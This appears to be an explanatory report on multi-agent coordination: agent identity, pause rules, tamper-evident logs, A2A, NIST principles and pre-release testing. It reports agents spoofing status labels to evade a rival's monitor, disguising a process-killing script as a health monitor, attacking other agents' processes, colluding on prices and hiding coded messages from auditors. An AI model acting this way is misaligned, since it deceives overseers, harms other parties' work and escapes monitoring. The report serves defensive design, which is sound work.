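NIST reports that people commonly let agents use their passwords, so other systems can't tell the agent from the person. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. These credentials should expire quickly, because long-lived keys don't prove who is using them, so any agent that finds one in a log or settings file can use it.

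An identity also has to be hard to fake. Amazon requires shopping agents to identify themselves with a short piece of text in their web requests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse, which doesn't send this text. But any program could send it. In the backend dispute, one Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program report "typescript" in status checks so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone. A cryptographic signature would be harder to fake because it requires a secret key.

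Systems built to identify people don't work as well for software agents. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* points out that operators can copy agents in large numbers and that some agents exist for only seconds. An agent's abilities may also change while its permissions stay the same. If a copied agent shares its original's key, a signature can't show which of them acted.

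A lasting identity would also let agents respond to one another's past behaviour, which is how cooperation survives in repeated games. An agent that can change its name after every betrayal doesn't risk losing other agents' future cooperation. Tying each name to an owner makes such name changes harder.

Disclosure has risks too. An agent willing to attack can use a label to find a rival's processes, and sellers can use labels to recognise one another. A label that gives an owner and a contact but omits prices, plans and the underlying model would limit both risks.

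### When to stop and ask

A person has to decide whether the backend should be in Rust or Go, because partitions, locks and quotas can't resolve that question. Agents therefore need a rule for when to stop and ask, and the hard part is choosing what triggers it. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who get too many approval requests start to click "allow" without reading them. An agent that asked about every unfamiliar file would quickly cause this.

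A better trigger is a change that two agents keep reversing. Wikipedia's bots rarely reverted each other back and forth on the same article, so this rule would have ignored most of their routine maintenance, but it would have flagged the conflict between FrescoBot and Mathbot long before their 41st revert.

An agent that pauses may lose to one that carries on, so the system should enforce the pause on both sides, for example by refusing new leases on the disputed file until a person decides. An automatic pause also helps when an agent ignores its instructions. Huang and colleagues report that agents with fixed roles tended to continue their tasks when they met conflicts or ambiguity, instead of asking for clarification. In another test, a participant that only summarised the discussion was not enough to break a deadlock between agents with different constraints, so whoever receives the request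 needs the authority to settle the matter.

When agents belong to different firms, it may be unclear who has that authority. The server's operator can pause both jobs but may not know which is more urgent. Before sharing the server, the firms could agree on an order of priority or name someone to decide. They also need a fallback for nights when nobody answers, such as restoring the last version that neither agent disputed and letting both continue with other work.

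### Telling an accident from an attack

If the invoice job fails overnight, its owner will want to know whether the index agent stopped it by accident. FedScoop notes that when an agent uses an employee's account, a log may not show whether the employee or the agent acted. Giving the agent its own account solves this problem but doesn't reveal why the agent acted.

To judge an agent's purpose, investigators need to know what it could see before it acted, what it changed and what it did next. If the log shows that the index agent stopped every process more than six hours old, including one of its own, that looks like tidying. It looks like an attack if the agent looked up the owner of each process, stopped only the invoice agent's and did so again whenever they restarted, even though it had plenty of memory. The second log still wouldn't be proof, because the agent might have mistaken the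 invoice job for malware, but it would justify examining the agent's written reasoning.

Logs should record the effects of an agent's actions, because the agent's own descriptions can mislead. In the backend dispute, an Opus 4.8 agent gave a script for killing rival processes a harmless name and noted that it should pretend to be a system health monitor. A useful log would have to list the processes the script stopped as well as its name.

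An agent with administrator rights may be able to edit a log on its own machine, so the log should go to a separate machine that the agent can't control. Each entry can include a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its code no longer matches the one recorded in the next entry, and an auditor with an independent copy of the latest code can detect the change. The auditor can't use the codes to find events that the system never recorded.

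Detailed logs can expose confidential work to the other firm. The server's operator could keep the full record and give each firm only the entries that affect its own agent, with the rest available to investigators after an incident.

### What A2A supplies

Some of these measures need a common message format, and the best-known standard for agents is Agent2Agent (A2A). According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. The first stable version appeared in March 2026, and the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August, backed by more than 150 organisations.

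An agent that uses A2A publishes a card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can read the card, send the first agent a task and get back the result. The Agentic AI Foundation lists standard labels for a task's progress, such as "submitted", "working", "completed" and "rejected". A2A complements the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data.

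A2A makes agents less likely to misread each other's requests, at least in the parts of a message that it standardises. It doesn't define words like "urgent", which two firms may use differently, or describe how the other agent works internally, including which tools it uses.

A2A is designed for an agent that is looking for help. The index agent isn't looking for an invoice service, so it has no reason to search for the invoice agent's card. If they collide on the disk, they can use A2A to talk only if both support it and one can find the other.

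Even then, the index agent has to decide whether to believe that the invoice job needs 40 gigabytes, which signatures, authentication and permission checks don't show. The stable version of A2A allows signed cards, but the vendor article *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that a signature shows only where a card came from and that nobody altered it. The receiving system must check separately whether the sender has permission to make a request. An early version of Google's specification already required servers to authenticate every request.

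Anthropic tested how well agents judge reports from known senders. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about things it couldn't observe. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the listener could catch the lies by comparing them, but nobody had warned it that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Signatures wouldn't have helped, because the listener already knew who sent each report and had to judge whether it was true.

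Making agents more suspicious could cause the opposite mistake. In another Anthropic test, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these private facts pointed to the better one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The groups needed to give more weight to a lone dissenting report, which a suspicious agent might dismiss.

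A2A also doesn't bind agents to their promises. The invoice agent can accept a task, report that it is working and then abandon it. A lease is a stronger guarantee because the storage system enforces it whatever the agents intend.

Better messages don't change what agents gain by acting selfishly, for example by flooding a shared service. Payments could change this by letting one agent compensate another for waiting. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A with a protocol for authorising payments between shopping and merchant agents. Agents would still need a reason to offer a fair price and a way to enforce the deal.

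### Official standards in late 2026

Official work has concentrated on identity and permission. In February 2026, the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how organisations might identify agents and which existing standards they could adapt. It received about 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

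NIST followed this in October with ten principles, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it hasn't yet published its practical guide.

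Other bodies are working on parts of the same problem. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes an Internet Engineering Task Force group that is developing cryptographic authentication for automated programs that visit websites. The International Telecommunication Union scheduled the first in-person meeting of its group on trust and identity for November 30. In Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, a World Bank specialist says the means to confirm whether an agent has the authority to take a specific action are still "to be built".

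The server's operator could use this work to find out who owns each agent and whether it may use the disk. But both agents may have valid identities and permission to write to the same file. The operator would still need a lock, and the firms would have to decide whose job comes first.

### When a channel does harm

Anthropic suggests that a central forum, where agents could agree on good practice, might prevent floods like the one in its job queue. It adds that this would depend on the agents' instructions, their motives and how readily their model cooperates. But a communication channel can also help sellers collude, as it did in Anthropic's pricing game, where closing the channel didn't fully solve the problem.

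Whether to give agents a communication channel depends partly on who their cooperation would harm. Agents that maintain one firm's servers can probably discuss their plans freely. Agents that sell competing goods may need to coordinate access to a shared delivery system, but they have no legitimate need to discuss prices.

An operator can restrict such agents to short, structured messages, such as ones that name a file and give the time when the sender will be finished with it. Agents can still hide a code in these messages. For example, a seller that can choose among 1,000 finishing times can use each to represent a different price. Letting the lock service set the times prevents this. The operator can also keep the messages for auditors, although a well-designed code would be hard for them to spot.

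### What to measure before release

Before release, developers can estimate how their agents are likely to interact. They can start by listing everything each agent reads, changes or uses up, to find where the agents' goals overlap. They can then run each agent alone and alongside the others. If the invoice agent finishes 95% of its jobs alone but only 70% alongside the index agent, their interaction prevents a quarter of its jobs from being finished. Developers should also check whether both agents' final results can exist at once, which they couldn't in the backend dispute.

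Designers should calculate the capacity ratio from peak demand, not average demand. A server that can process six jobs an hour and receives two an hour on average has an average ratio of 3. But if nine agents start at two o'clock, the ratio for that hour is 6/9, or 0.67, and at least three jobs will have to wait. Starting some of the agents at three o'clock would solve the problem without any communication.

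To measure similarity, developers can put agents in the same situation many times, separately, and record what they choose. If *p*_j and *q*_j are the shares of runs in which two agents choose option *j*, the chance that they match is

Σ_j *p*_j × *q*_j

A high result is desirable if the agents need to use the same log format, but a problem if they need to use different servers. The test should use the agents' actual instructions and include models that other firms are likely to run.

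Finally, developers should test how the agents behave when communication fails. They can run the same tasks with messages delivered normally, delayed, altered and blocked. They can also cut the channel partway through a task, when an agent may be holding a lease or relying on a promise. They should count completed tasks, repeated requests, reversed changes and attempts to stop another agent's processes.

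Detecting rare attacks takes many test runs. If agents attack in 3% of runs, 100 test runs still have about a 5% chance of showing no attack. In 1,000 nightly runs, the same agents would attack about 30 times.
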